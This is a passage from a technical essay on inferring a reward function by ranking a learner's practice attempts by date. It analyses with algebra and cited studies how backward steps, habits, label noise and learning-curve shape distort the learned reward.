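1. Watch many gradient learners that start from random settings. The difference between two successive settings, divided by a step size, is a noisy estimate of the slope of the expected reward.
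2. Estimate the slope at other settings by giving the most weight to observations nearby.
3. Use these slopes to guide a random walk that spends more time where the expected reward is high. The logarithm of the time spent at each setting gives the expected reward, up to scale and a constant.

The result is a score for each setting of the policy, not a reward for events such as touching a buoy. *Finite-Sample Bounds for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Passive Langevin Dynamics* (2023) provides guarantees for this approach when the number of observations is limited. The approach weights nearby observations, so it converges slowly where data are scarce. *Malliavin Calculus for Counterfactual Gradient Estimation in Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy and Snow, 2026) replaces this weighting with an estimate whose error shrinks with the square root of the number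 of runs.

These methods can cope with some backward steps. Krishnamurthy and Snow's learner follows the gradient plus random noise, which sometimes pushes it the wrong way. But when a person tests a bad idea, her backward steps all go in the same direction. The observer also needs the learner's slopes, and in Krishnamurthy and Snow's version how those slopes change, but a record of human practice contains neither.

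### Doing without improvement at each step

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume only that the learner does well in the long run. They first consider a *no-regret* learner, whose average loss compared with always making the best choice shrinks towards zero. An observer can guess that the learner's latest action is the best one, and over time these guesses will be nearly as good as the learner's own choices. But the observer can't learn how much better the best action is, or how the others compare.

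Recovering the whole reward requires a stronger assumption: the learner chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(βR̂), and R̂ approaches the true reward. Here R̂ is her current estimate of the reward, and β measures how consistently she acts on it. The observer counts how often she chose each action and takes logarithms of the counts. If yellow is worth 1, red is worth −1 and β = 1, she will eventually choose yellow about 88% of the time, and ln(0.88 / 0.12) gives the correct difference of 2.

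This method ignores the order of the choices, but its estimate depends on how much of the record the learner spent exploring. Suppose she chose red 70% of the time while exploring and 12% of the time afterwards. If exploration took up 3% of the record, the estimated difference would be 1.84. If it took up 30%, the estimate would be only 0.88. So the method suits a long record in which most of the learning happened early. The learner must also keep choosing the worse actions occasionally, since estimates for rare actions are poor. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove these results but report no experiments.

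Kim and colleagues also don't need an order. For each demonstrator, the observer sets a limit on how far from optimal that demonstrator could be, and the method keeps only the rewards consistent with all these limits. Someone with a record of practice could treat each phase as a separate demonstrator and set a generous limit for a suspected dip, so that phase would rule out few rewards. But a limit that is too strict can rule out the true reward, and the order of the attempts doesn't provide the limits, so they would have to come from scores or from someone who knows the task.

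Exploration can even help an observer who knows how the learner explores. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (2021) studies learners who choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. With two options, the error in the estimated reward is inversely proportional to the square root of the reward the learner gave up, so giving up four times as much halves the error. *DIML* (2026) applies a related idea to groups by simulating how several agents learn and adjusting their incentives until the simulated behaviour matches the record. Both methods depend on a good model of the learner, which is harder to get for a person than for an algorithm.

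An observer who can intervene has another option. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) shows how to learn what no-regret agents want by offering them payments that depend on their actions. In the harbour game, an observer could offer to pay the player for touching red buoys and find out how large a payment changes her choice, but only while she is still playing.

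## Working out what wrongly ordered attempts do to the reward

T-REX tolerated some wrongly ordered pairs and failed with others. The reasons are hard to see in a neural network, but a few lines of algebra show them when the reward is simply a weighted sum of features.

### Where the fit starts

Suppose the observer describes each attempt by a few features, such as the numbers of yellow and red buoys the player touched. The reward learner gives each feature a weight, and an attempt's return is the sum of its features times their weights. For any pair of attempts, write x for the later attempt's features minus the earlier one's, and w for the weights, so that the returns differ by w·x. A time-ordered ranking always labels the later attempt the winner, so fitting the Bradley–Terry model means choosing w to minimise

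L(w) = mean of log(1 + exp(−w·x))

over all pairs. Nothing in this formula depends on whether the player got better.

Before training, the weights are zero and the model gives each attempt in a pair a 50% chance of winning. The loss falls fastest in the direction

−∇L(0) = ½ × mean of x

The mean of x is the *drift* of the player's behaviour, which is how much more of each feature a later attempt contains, on average, than an earlier one. The weights therefore start by moving in the direction of the drift, whether or not it is an improvement. If later attempts have two more yellow buoys on average, the weight on yellow buoys starts to rise, and it would rise just as fast if yellow buoys lowered her score.

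Attempts near the ends of the record affect the drift most. In a record of n attempts, attempt i is the later one in i − 1 pairs and the earlier one in n − i, so its features have a net count of 2i − n − 1. With twenty attempts, the net count is −15 for the third and +15 for the eighteenth. A bad experiment therefore starts out with a negative weight, as it should, if it was the third try, but with a positive weight if it was the eighteenth.

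The drift is also proportional to the slope of a straight line fitted to the feature against the attempt number. An observer can calculate this slope in a spreadsheet before training anything.

### One feature

With a single feature, the loss has only one valley, so the final weight has the same sign as the drift. The easiest case to solve is one in which the feature changes by the same amount d in every pair. Say that more of the feature is truly better, and that it goes up in a share p of the pairs and down in the rest. The loss is lowest when the model's probability that the later attempt wins equals p, which gives

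w = ln(p / (1 − p)) / d

For d = 1, the fitted weights are:

| Share of pairs going the right way | Fitted weight |
|---|---|
| 85% | 1.73 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 40% | −0.41 |

Reducing the share of correctly ordered pairs from 85% to 60% removes about three quarters of the weight but keeps its sign. At 40%, the sign flips, and the reward learner infers that the player dislikes something she wants. Small changes near 50% can flip the sign, since 51% gives a weight of 0.04 and 49% gives −0.04. In a record of twenty attempts, those two percentages differ by about four pairs, and one unlucky attempt affects 19.

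If the later attempt has more of the feature in every pair, the weight grows without limit. So the size of a weight learned from dates mostly reflects how regularly the feature increased, and is weak evidence of how much the player cares about it.

When changes differ in size, the share of correctly ordered pairs doesn't determine whether the reward learner gets the sign right. In the invented records from the opening section, ordering attempts by date puts 47% of pairs in the right order for the player who collapses halfway and 45% for the one who gets worse and then improves sharply. With the score as the feature, the drift is −3.5 points for the first player and +6.6 for the second. The reward learner therefore gets the sign wrong for the first and right for the second, even though the second record has the lower order accuracy.

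### Shrinkage, bias and reversal

An observer who knew the true returns could split the pairs into those the dates put in the right order, a share p, and those they put in the wrong order. Let a be the better attempt's features minus the worse one's, averaged over the rightly ordered pairs, and let b be the same average over the wrongly ordered pairs. Then

drift = p·a − (1 − p)·b

If wrong pairs look just like right ones apart from the label, then a = b and the drift is (2p − 1)·a. With 85% of pairs in the right order, the drift is 70% of a. With 60%, it is 20% of a but points the same way. Random errors cause this shrinkage when fewer than half the pairs are wrong. Wrong pairs often compare attempts of similar quality, which makes b smaller than a. If b still points in the same direction as a, the drift shrinks less than the formula gives. This is probably why T-REX still worked when neighbouring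 attempts were swapped.

If a = b and most pairs are wrongly ordered, then 2p − 1 is negative and every weight changes sign.

If b points in a different direction from a, the wrongly ordered pairs have something in common, which biases the learned reward. Some features lose more weight than others, and some gain weight they shouldn't have. The weight on a single feature can reverse even when most pairs are in the right order.

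Shrinkage on its own does little harm, because halving every weight leaves all attempts in the same order. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) illustrates shrinkage with a judge who behaves as though all differences in return were half their true size. If the judge used to get a pair right 90% of the time, the judge now gets it right 75% of the time. Shrinkage matters when a machine adds the learned reward to something of fixed size, such as a penalty for straining a robot's joints, because the penalty may then outweigh the reward.

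It helps to measure the direction of the weights separately from their size. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the angle between the learned weights and the true ones, which is 0° if the weights have only shrunk and 180° if they have completely reversed. The angle depends on the units of the features, but it is convenient for comparing examples.

### A habit that grows with practice

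The boat player stays closer to the left bank as her tries go on. Suppose this is only a habit, worth nothing, while each yellow buoy is worth 1. In 70% of pairs the later attempt has one more yellow buoy, and in 30% it has one fewer. In 90% of pairs the later attempt is one boat length closer to the bank, and in 10% it is one length further away, regardless of the buoys. The fitted weights are

- yellow buoys: ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85
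- closeness to the bank: ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20

The true weights are 1 and 0, so the angle is 69°. A machine with this reward would give up two yellow buoys to get one boat length closer to the bank. The reward learner has correctly worked out that yellow buoys are good, but it gives the habit more weight because the habit is more closely correlated with the date than her results are.

A true ranking would have prevented this. The attempt with more yellow buoys would be ranked higher in every pair, including those where it was further from the bank. The number of yellow buoys would then explain all the labels, and its weight would keep growing while the weight on the bank stayed small.

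Ranking attempts by date rewards whatever best predicts the date. A clock would be ideal, but anything in the record that changes steadily could serve the same purpose, such as wear on a tool, a growing beard or the season outside the window. An observer who uses dates therefore has as much reason to hide clues to the date as Brown and colleagues had to hide the score from their networks.

Reward learners pick up irrelevant features even without dates. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes a simulated robot arm whose true reward depended on the distance to a target and the effort used. The learned reward also favoured high joint speeds, so the robot spun fast and reached states absent from the training data. Removing the irrelevant features generally helped, but not in a feeding task, where the misleading correlation involved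 a feature that did matter, the distance between spoon and target. An observer therefore can't rely on deleting suspicious features, and in the harbour game she doesn't know whether the left bank is one of them.

### One bad attempt in nine

In the earlier case, a player's sixth attempt is the worst of nine, so ranking by date gets 5 of 36 pairs (14%) wrong. Suppose she touches 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 0, 6, 7 and 8 yellow buoys over the nine attempts, and only one red buoy, on the sixth. Each yellow buoy is worth 1 and each red buoy −1.

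To reproduce the date order, a reward must place the sixth attempt above the fifth, which has five yellow buoys, and below the seventh, which has six. This is possible only if a red buoy is worth between five and six yellow ones. The weights are then about 125° from the true weights, and a machine that follows them will seek out red buoys.

This problem is hard to see at the start of training, when the drift is 2.5 for yellow and 0.06 for red. Red already has the wrong sign, but its weight is so small that the early weights still place the sixth attempt last and rank all nine correctly. The damage comes later, as the reward learner fits the five remaining pairs, which red buoys explain perfectly. If the bad attempt had come fourth, red would have started out slightly negative, but matching the full order would still have required a red buoy to be worth more than three yellow ones. Stopping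 early or penalising large weights should limit the damage, while training until the reward reproduces every pair risks making it worse.

### What experiments with wrong labels found

Developers of language models use the same loss to learn from people's comparisons of answers, and they have studied wrong labels in some detail. If one answer in a pair would win 90% of the time and a fifth of the labels are swapped at random, that answer wins only 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74% of the time, and the fitted difference in reward falls from 2.20 to 1.05. At this error rate, the fitted difference can't exceed 1.39, however large the true difference is, so large differences shrink more than small ones. The order of the answers stays the same as long as the error rate is below one half.

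In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward with the right order is enough to improve on a machine's starting policy, though it may not lead to the best policy. They also show that one-sided errors, such as those of a judge who tends to favour one model's answers whatever their quality, are equivalent to random errors at an average rate, and that certain loss functions then find the same reward as they would from clean labels.

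Nishimori and colleagues assume that errors are less likely than not, whichever item is better. A ranking by date violates this assumption because it is wrong every time the earlier attempt is better, and never otherwise. Treating the errors in the red buoy example as random, at a rate of 14%, would ignore this pattern.

Random errors behave roughly as the algebra predicts. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two reward models on human comparisons after swapping up to half of the labels. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the average reward gap between preferred and rejected answers in the smaller model, while the larger model required about 33%. At 50%, confident correct predictions had nearly disappeared but confident wrong ones had not become more common, so the swaps had erased the learned preferences without reversing them.

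*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similarly gradual decline. A reward model's average score on a standard test fell from 0.843 with clean labels to 0.804 with a quarter of the labels replaced at random, 0.757 with half replaced, and 0.532 with all replaced. Guessing gives about 0.5. Half of random labels are right by chance, so replacing half of the labels makes only about a quarter of them wrong.

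Three of Wu's other results are less reassuring.

- Swapping 10% of labels reduced accuracy on held-out pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, so the usual check would have missed it.
- With 30% swapped, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 to 0.29. The errors had nothing to do with length, but as the real signal weakened, the model relied more on a superficial one.
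- Swapping the 30% of pairs that were closest in quality nearly destroyed the reward, while swapping the 30% that were furthest apart left it largely intact.

The last result is the opposite of what happens in a linear reward learner, where pairs with large differences count most. Wu swapped all of the closest pairs, whereas in a practice record, ordering attempts by date puts some close pairs in the right order by chance, and those offset the wrong ones. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that errors between similar attempts are always harmless.

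More data can average out random errors. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), about a third of 300,000 labels differed from the noiseless ones, yet performance followed much the same trend as with clean labels. But the theory predicts that noisy labels require more comparisons, and a person with twenty attempts can supply only 190, one for each pair of attempts.

Formulas can also correct the loss for wrong labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes one for labels that are wrong at a known rate ε. For each pair, it takes 1 − ε times the loss with the given label, subtracts ε times the loss with the opposite label, and divides the result by 1 − 2ε. The divisor is zero at ε = 0.5, where the labels contain no information.

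The correction divides the starting direction for a time-ordered ranking, which is half the drift, by 1 − 2ε. This makes it longer without changing where it points, and at an error rate of 40% it becomes five times as long. The correction can therefore undo shrinkage, but if the drift points towards a habit or a mistake, it strengthens the push in that direction.

Systematic errors are harder to deal with. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers judges whose condition pushes their choices in a consistent direction. If this raises the chance of preferring one of two equally good answers from 50% to 53%, the fitted rewards for the two answers differ by 0.12 when they should be equal. Training a machine to maximise the reward can make this small difference much more visible, and collecting more labels of the same kind does not reliably help. *Evaluating Feature Dependent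 Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that methods designed for uniform errors often have trouble detecting errors that depend on features of the behaviour. A player's slump produces errors of this kind, because it usually comes with a particular way of playing.

### Reversing the time labels

One robot experiment, on delayed actions rather than practice, compared correct, random and reversed time labels. A robot's control model takes time to compute its next movements, so the scene may have changed by the time the robot carries them out. In *DEFLECT*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to allow for this. They took two moments from a recording of an expert and had a frozen copy of the model plan movements from each. They then trained the model to prefer the plan based on the later moment, even though in use it would have only the earlier picture. The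 labels came from the timestamps alone, and nobody checked which plan worked better.

They then repeated the training with the same pairs and different labels. The table gives average success on four groups of simulated tasks.

| Training | All delays | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Later plan preferred | 85.76% | 73.10% |
| Imitation of the expert only | 78.71% | 62.25% |
| Random labels | 75.14% | 53.20% |
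| Earlier plan preferred | 62.13% | 36.50% |

Before this training, the model succeeded 74.20% of the time. Random labels cancelled most of the benefit of further imitation, and reversed labels left the model's success rate 12 points lower than where it started. This fits the algebra, in which the model learns nothing from random labels and the opposite of what it should from reversed ones.

The training also included imitation of the expert in every case, which probably softened the effect of bad labels. There is no expert to imitate when a reward is learned from dates alone. When Zhu and colleagues removed the imitation on a different set of tasks, success fell from 89.2% to 15.1% even with the correct labels.

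The correct labels worked because a plan based on a newer picture usually fits the scene better. A person's later attempt has no comparable advantage. They may know more by then, but they may also be tired or trying something silly.

### When the model of the player is slightly wrong

"Later is better" is a model of how a person's behaviour relates to her aims, and it will never be exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the consequences of such errors depend on what the reward is for. An observer who only wants to imitate the person may not mind a wrong reward if the imitation works, but one who wants to know what she is trying to achieve should mind a great deal.

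Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how much a small error in the model of the demonstrator can distort the inferred reward. They showed that, when actions vary continuously, a demonstrator can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model and still, in the worst case, lead the observer to infer a reward whose squared error is more than half the largest possible. This worst case is contrived, since it distorts the demonstrator's behaviour at exactly the actions the observer happened to see.

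But they also prove that, under a condition called strong log-concavity, the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. Roughly, this condition rules out cases where raising a reward makes an action less attractive and then more attractive again.

One of their tests used a demonstrator who was still learning. They stopped training a simulated pilot early in a spacecraft-landing game and inferred the position of the landing pad as though the pilot were nearly optimal. The error grew at most in proportion to the gap between the pilot's behaviour and the assumed behaviour. This is encouraging for someone with records of mildly clumsy practice. But the half-trained pilot was still aiming for the pad, and only the pad's position was unknown, so the test doesn't cover someone who spends half the record heading somewhere else.

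Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to measuring the error by squared distance. By that measure, weights of 0.01 and −0.01 are very close, but they lead to opposite behaviour. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that is unaffected by scale and shaping, and is zero only if two rewards rank all policies the same way.

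The common models of behaviour do badly by this stricter standard, because an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can lead to a very different inferred reward. This is partly because a person who barely likes yellow buoys acts almost the same as one who barely dislikes them. A slight error in the discount factor, or in the assumed effects of each action, can also produce a reward nearly unrelated to the true one. The models do tolerate any error in the parameter for how consistently a person picks the better action, because that error only rescales the reward.

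These theorems are about inferring a reward from a policy, not from a ranking, but in both cases an error in scale is tolerable while an error in direction is not. Knowing what kind of error to expect can also help a lot. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that treating an irrational person as merely noisy harmed the inferred reward far more than the kind of irrationality did when the observer knew which kind to expect.

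### Getting worse at one thing or better at its opposite

Suppose a player touches eight yellow buoys on her first try, seven on her second, and so on down to none. Two explanations predict exactly this record. She may want to touch yellow buoys but be getting tired, or she may have discovered that touching them loses points and be learning to avoid them.

For any reward R, if returns under R fall throughout the record, returns under −R rise throughout it. The attempts, dates and labels are the same whether the true reward is R or −R. A reward learner that assumes later attempts are better must therefore learn the same reward in both cases, and that reward will be close to −R. Recording more attempts of the same kind or using a better neural network won't help.

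*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this. It splits a person into a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all her skill and mistakes. Any reward fits any behaviour if the observer is free to choose the planner. In particular, if planner p with reward R produces some behaviour, then a planner that reverses the reward it receives and then acts as p would produces the same behaviour when given −R, because the two reversals cancel.

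Armstrong and Mindermann show that the observer can't reject the second explanation for being too complicated. Describing a reversed planner takes only a few more symbols than describing the original, so both explanations are about equally simple. Some useless explanations are simpler still, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to act as she does. The proof assumes that the observer knows both the behaviour and the environment perfectly, so the difficulty doesn't come from missing data.

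They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people want or how rational they are that can't be inferred from any amount of behaviour. "People get better with practice" is one such assumption. It lets the observer choose R over −R, but the observer can't confirm it from the record alone.

If the observer knew that a player had got steadily worse, perhaps because she was losing her eyesight, reversing every label would make the record as useful as one of steady progress. A single trusted comparison between two attempts would also be enough to choose between R and −R, if those were the only candidates. In a real record the player probably improved in some stretches and not in others, so the observer needs to know how often people's later attempts are better.

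## Estimating how often a later attempt is better

How often a later attempt is better depends on how much average performance rose between the two attempts and how much individual results vary. An observer can estimate order accuracy from rough figures for both, taken from a few scored attempts or from other people learning the same task, without scoring the whole record.

### The formula

Suppose a player's average performance rises by Δ between two attempts, and her single results vary independently around that average with standard deviation σ. The later result minus the earlier one then averages Δ. The standard deviation of this difference is σ√2, because luck affects both attempts. If the variation follows a normal distribution,

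P(later attempt is better) = Φ(Δ / (σ√2))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

| Δ/σ | Chance that the later attempt is better |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 64% |
| 1 | 76% |
| 2 | 92% |

Δ has to be about 1.47σ for the later attempt in a single pair to have an 85% chance of being better, the level at which T-REX still worked on Hopper. If average performance falls by σ, the same formula gives the later attempt only a 24% chance of being better.

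Even when a player is learning, each attempt is only slightly more likely than not to be better than the one before, because one attempt usually adds little skill and luck affects both results in full. The boat player whose skill rises by 0.2σ per attempt beats her previous result only 56% of the time. Over ten attempts her skill rises by 2σ, and the later result is better 92% of the time.

The expected order accuracy of a whole record is the average of these chances over all pairs. For twenty attempts by this player, it is about 79%, so ranking by date gets about a fifth of the pairs wrong even though her skill rises with every attempt.

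If results vary more at some stages than at others, √(σ₁² + σ₂²) replaces σ√2, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations at the two attempts. *A shift in task routines during the learning of a motor skill* reports that the speed of people practising a sequence of movements became more variable partway through training, while their average speed stayed the same.

The errors in two attempts can also be correlated, for example because the player was tired for both. If the correlation is ρ, the standard deviation of the difference is σ√(2(1 − ρ)). With ρ = 0.5, a rise of σ gives the later attempt an 84% chance of being better, compared with 76% when ρ = 0. So two attempts on the same evening are easier to order than the basic formula implies, provided the player learned something between them.

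### Measuring the noise

For real figures, one can turn to Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, who analysed 25,280 learning curves from Lumosity, a website of short brain-training games. Each curve holds one person's first 500 plays of one game. The four games asked players to:

- say whether a symbol matched the previous one
- say whether a symbol matched the one two places back
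- give the direction of the middle bird in a flock
- list words that begin with three given letters

Donner and Hardy rescaled each game's scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across all players and plays.

The next step was to separate luck from learning, using a method that works for any record with scores. The observer takes three consecutive scores, adds the first and third, and subtracts twice the second. If skill rises by the same amount from each attempt to the next, the skill part cancels and only luck remains. Scores of 12, 13 and 14 give 0, while scores of 12, 17 and 14 give −8. The variance of the result is 6σ², where σ² is the variance of luck in a single attempt. To estimate σ², the observer squares the result for every run of three attempts, takes the average and divides by six.

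This gave a noise variance of 0.096, so σ is about 0.31. Average performance must therefore rise by about 0.45 on the standardised scale for a later play to have an 85% chance of beating an earlier one.

The true σ is probably somewhat higher, for two reasons. First, before making their estimate, Donner and Hardy removed unusually low scores that did not fit the rest of a player's curve, less than 2% of all scores. Someone ranking attempts by date without scores couldn't remove these. Second, the three-attempt method only detects luck that changes quickly. A month of poor sleep lowers three neighbouring results by about the same amount, so it cancels out just as skill does, but it still affects a comparison between that month and the next.

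### How far apart two plays must be

To turn 0.45 into a number of plays, we need a learning curve. The one below is an assumption, not Donner and Hardy's fit:

average score at play t = u − 2 / t^(1/4)

The constant u, the level the player approaches, cancels out of every comparison. The curve rises by about 1.6 over 500 plays, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. That total is realistic, because Donner and Hardy's regression implies that a 50-year-old climbed between 50 and 60 percentile points from start to finish, a rise of at least 1.4 on the standardised scale.

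| Earlier play | Chance that the next play is better | Plays apart for a 76% chance | Plays apart for an 85% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 77% | 1 | 2 |
| 10th | 52% | 27 | 70 |
| 50th | 50.3% | 369 | more than the record holds |
| 100th | 50.1% | more than the record holds | more than the record holds |

For any play after the 27th on this curve, the chance that a later play is better never reaches 85%, even if the later play is the 500th. Order accuracy is about 71% over the first twenty plays but only about 62% over all 500, because most of the added pairs come from the nearly flat part of the curve. Ranking plays by date can therefore be less accurate on a longer record, even if the player never stops improving.

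A different learning curve would give different figures, and the steep start is the least certain part. *Refining the Law of Practice* compared mathematical descriptions of how people speed up with practice. In most kinds of task, the evidence favoured a *delayed* exponential curve, in which rapid improvement doesn't begin straight away. For a learner like that, the later of two attempts would also be better only about half the time among the first few attempts.

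Donner and Hardy found that a single play is a poor guide to the next score. A model that predicted each score only from the previous one explained 34% of the variance left after they subtracted the noise, while a smooth curve fitted to all 500 scores explained 86%.

### Why average curves look too smooth

It would be a mistake to judge one person's record by a published learning curve, since most published curves are averages over many people.

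Averaging over many players reduces the effect of luck. If the scores of 100 players each have a standard deviation of 5 points, their average has a standard deviation of only 0.5. If players improved by one point per try, the average would rise on most tries, but the improvement would be hard to see in any one player's results.

Averaging also hides when each person improved. Suppose nineteen players make twenty attempts each. Every player averages 0 points at first, then jumps to an average of 10. One player jumps after the first attempt, another after the second, and so on up to the nineteenth. The average of the nineteen curves is a straight line from 0 to 10, though none of the players improved gradually.

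Let σ be 1 point for each player. An observer who applies the formula to the straight line will expect an order accuracy of about 92%. The true accuracy averages 68% across the players. Pairs on either side of a player's leap are nearly always in the right order, but pairs on the same side are in the right order only half the time. Even the player who leaps halfway has an expected order accuracy of only 76%, and the one who leaps after her first attempt has 55%.

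*Slow or sudden*, a review of animal learning, traces psychologists' awareness of this problem to the 1930s, when Krechevsky argued that valid information about behaviour comes only from studying individuals. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* recounts Estes's 1956 warning that infinitely many different sets of individual curves could produce the same average. Donner and Hardy describe a 2004 study of animal conditioning by Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam, which found that individual animals often learned in abrupt steps that the smooth group curve concealed.

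The Lumosity records show the same contrast in people. A single smooth curve fitted the average for each game almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.99. But according to the Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection*, when Donner and Hardy fitted each player separately, one smooth curve best described only 14% to 22% of players, depending on the game. The others needed a series of curves joined end to end, most often two or three. Each new curve usually led to better performance than the one before, though often after a brief fall.

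Donner and Hardy required every piece to cover at least 50 plays, and they tested their procedure on simulated players. It wrongly split 18% of the curves that really had one piece and missed the break in 22% of those that had several. Since 78% to 86% of real players seemed to have several pieces, false alarms from noisy data can't explain the result. It is much less certain that each break marks a change of strategy, because Donner and Hardy saw only the scores, not how people played.

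In a doctoral thesis on skill acquisition, Anglim (2011) found that abrupt changes of strategy did occur but rarely caused a meaningful break in the time people took to complete a task. Many changes came early, when people were improving in other ways too, and a new strategy often took several trials to help. The benefit was also often small compared with the variation from trial to trial. A fairly smooth curve can therefore be genuine. But ranking attempts by date will still put some pairs in the wrong order, because the same variation that hides a sudden improvement also makes some later attempts worse than earlier ones.

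Researchers still disagree about the shape of an individual's learning curve. Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort argued in 2000 that people follow an exponential curve, which levels off sooner than the power law that usually fits averages. *How averaging individual curves transforms their shape* (2023) notes that averaging exponential curves tends to produce something like a power law. If so, the chance that the later of two attempts is better, late in one person's record, is even closer to 50% than a published average implies. In the Lumosity data, however, joined power laws fitted individuals very slightly better than joined exponentials, explaining 90.6% of the variance compared with 90.4%.

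### People who stop practising

The people in an average can also change as practice goes on. If weaker players give up, the average rises even if nobody improves.

In *The joint contribution of participation and performance to learning functions*, Steyvers and Benjamin (2019) looked for this effect in three Lumosity games by comparing people who quit early with people who kept playing. In Memory Match, where players recall the symbol two places back, those who quit early stopped after 15 to 25 games, and the others played at least 60. The table gives the average number of correct answers per game.

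| Age and group | Games 1–3 | Games 13–15 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71–80, quit early | 28.0 | 30.6 | 2.6 |
| 71–80, kept playing | 32.5 | 37.2 | 4.7 |
| 21–30, quit early | 51.2 | 63.9 | 12.7 |
| 21–30, kept playing | 52.9 | 65.4 | 12.5 |

Among the oldest players, the early quitters started lower and improved less. The two groups together averaged about 29.6 at the start. If the later average left out the quitters, it would be 37.2, an apparent gain of 7.6 answers even though neither group gained more than 4.7. Among players in their twenties, the two groups were much more alike.

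Steyvers and Benjamin also fitted a curve to each person's scores and extended the curves of those who had quit. The extended curves indicated that dropout had exaggerated the improvement in the ordinary averages, especially for older adults, and at all ages in Memory Match. This correction relies on guesses about how people would have scored in games they never played. To test the method, they hid the later scores of people who continued and tried to predict them. A power law did this better than an exponential, which tended to predict too little improvement. But people who quit may differ from people who stay, and Steyvers and Benjamin say they can't tell whether slow progress made people quit or people who were about to quit stopped trying.

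A single player's record has no dropouts. The bias arises when the player's attempts have no scores and an observer takes Δ from a group average instead. An average over people who all made the same number of attempts is then safer.

### Learning to sing a pitch

A study of singing practice in Chinese schools found that dropout can hide improvement as well as inflate it. Wei, Wang and Dong (2026), in *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education*, analysed 2.46 million sung notes from 1,074 learners. Software marked each note right or wrong. The average share of correct notes was 0.656 on a learner's first try at a pitch, 0.704 on the fifth and 0.727 on the thirtieth.

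Results that are either right or wrong don't follow a normal distribution, so order accuracy needs a different calculation. This calculation assumes that the first and thirtieth tries are independent.

- The later try is better if it is right and the first was wrong: 0.727 × 0.344 = 0.250.
- The earlier try is better if it was right and the later one is wrong: 0.656 × 0.273 = 0.179.

The other 57% of pairs are ties. The later try is better in 0.250 / 0.429, or about 58%, of the untied pairs, which is low for tries 29 repetitions apart. Tries by the same person aren't independent, because a good singer tends to get both right and a weak one both wrong. This makes ties more common and probably raises the 58% slightly.

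Many learners stopped before their thirtieth try at a pitch, so Wei and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 17,518 cases, about 12% of the total, in which a learner reached thirty tries. In these cases, the share of correct notes rose from 0.577 to 0.727, roughly twice the gain in the full data. By the same calculation, the later try is better in about 66% of untied pairs. The overall average understated the learning because it included many learners who sang a pitch well from the start and soon stopped practising it. However, the 66% figure is based on learners who kept working on pitches they found hard, and it may not apply to anyone else.

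Order accuracy also depends on what counts as one attempt. If an attempt were a passage of 60 independent notes of average difficulty, the rise from 0.656 to 0.727 would give the later passage about an 80% chance of having more correct notes. The learning is the same as before, but luck on single notes largely averages out. In practice, order accuracy would rise less because the notes are not independent, since a sore throat, for example, affects the whole passage.

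### No single failure rate

Studies of practice usually report average curves, not the share of later attempts that were better. Test retakes are an exception. *Should Students Take the ACT Again?* (Harmston, 2020) reports that more than 1.9 million students in the graduating class of 2018 took the ACT, an American college admission test, and 44% of them took it at least twice. Of those who retook it, 56% scored higher on the second test, 20% scored the same and 24% scored lower. The later attempt was therefore better in 70% of untied pairs, the share the formula gives for a rise of about 0.74σ.

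Even this figure probably overstates the effect of learning. A student who was unlucky the first time has more reason to try again, and would tend to score higher on the second test even without learning anything. The students also had a strong reason to improve and could study between the two tests, which may not be true of someone playing a boat game for fun.

No single failure rate holds for all skills. The later attempt is better in about 58% of untied pairs for single notes thirty tries apart, and in 70% for two sittings of a long exam. For the brain-training games, the assumed curve gives anything from 50.1% to well over 90%, depending on which two plays the observer compares. An observer who uses a rate from elsewhere should take it from people practising the same task, at the same stage, with attempts of the same length.

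Some studies report Kendall's tau, a standard measure of how well two rankings agree. If tau is between date and score and there are no ties, order accuracy is (1 + τ)/2, so a tau of 0.4 means that 70% of pairs are in the right order.

An observer with many records can also measure the rate directly. Suppose a coach has videos of 100 players, picks two attempts at random from each, and asks a judge who can't see the dates which attempt was better. If the judge picks the later attempt 70 times, the order accuracy for such players is probably between 61% and 79%. A single record of twenty attempts contains only ten pairs with no attempt in common, and if the judge picked the later attempt in seven of them, the order accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. With a record that short, the observer learns more by scoring all twenty attempts, and can then rank them by score.

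The judge's mistakes pull the result towards 50%. If the judge is right 80% of the time, whichever attempt is better, then a true order accuracy of 85% is measured as 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 71%. Subtracting the judge's error rate from the observed share and dividing by one minus twice that error rate recovers the true value: (0.71 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.85.

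## Recognising a plateau

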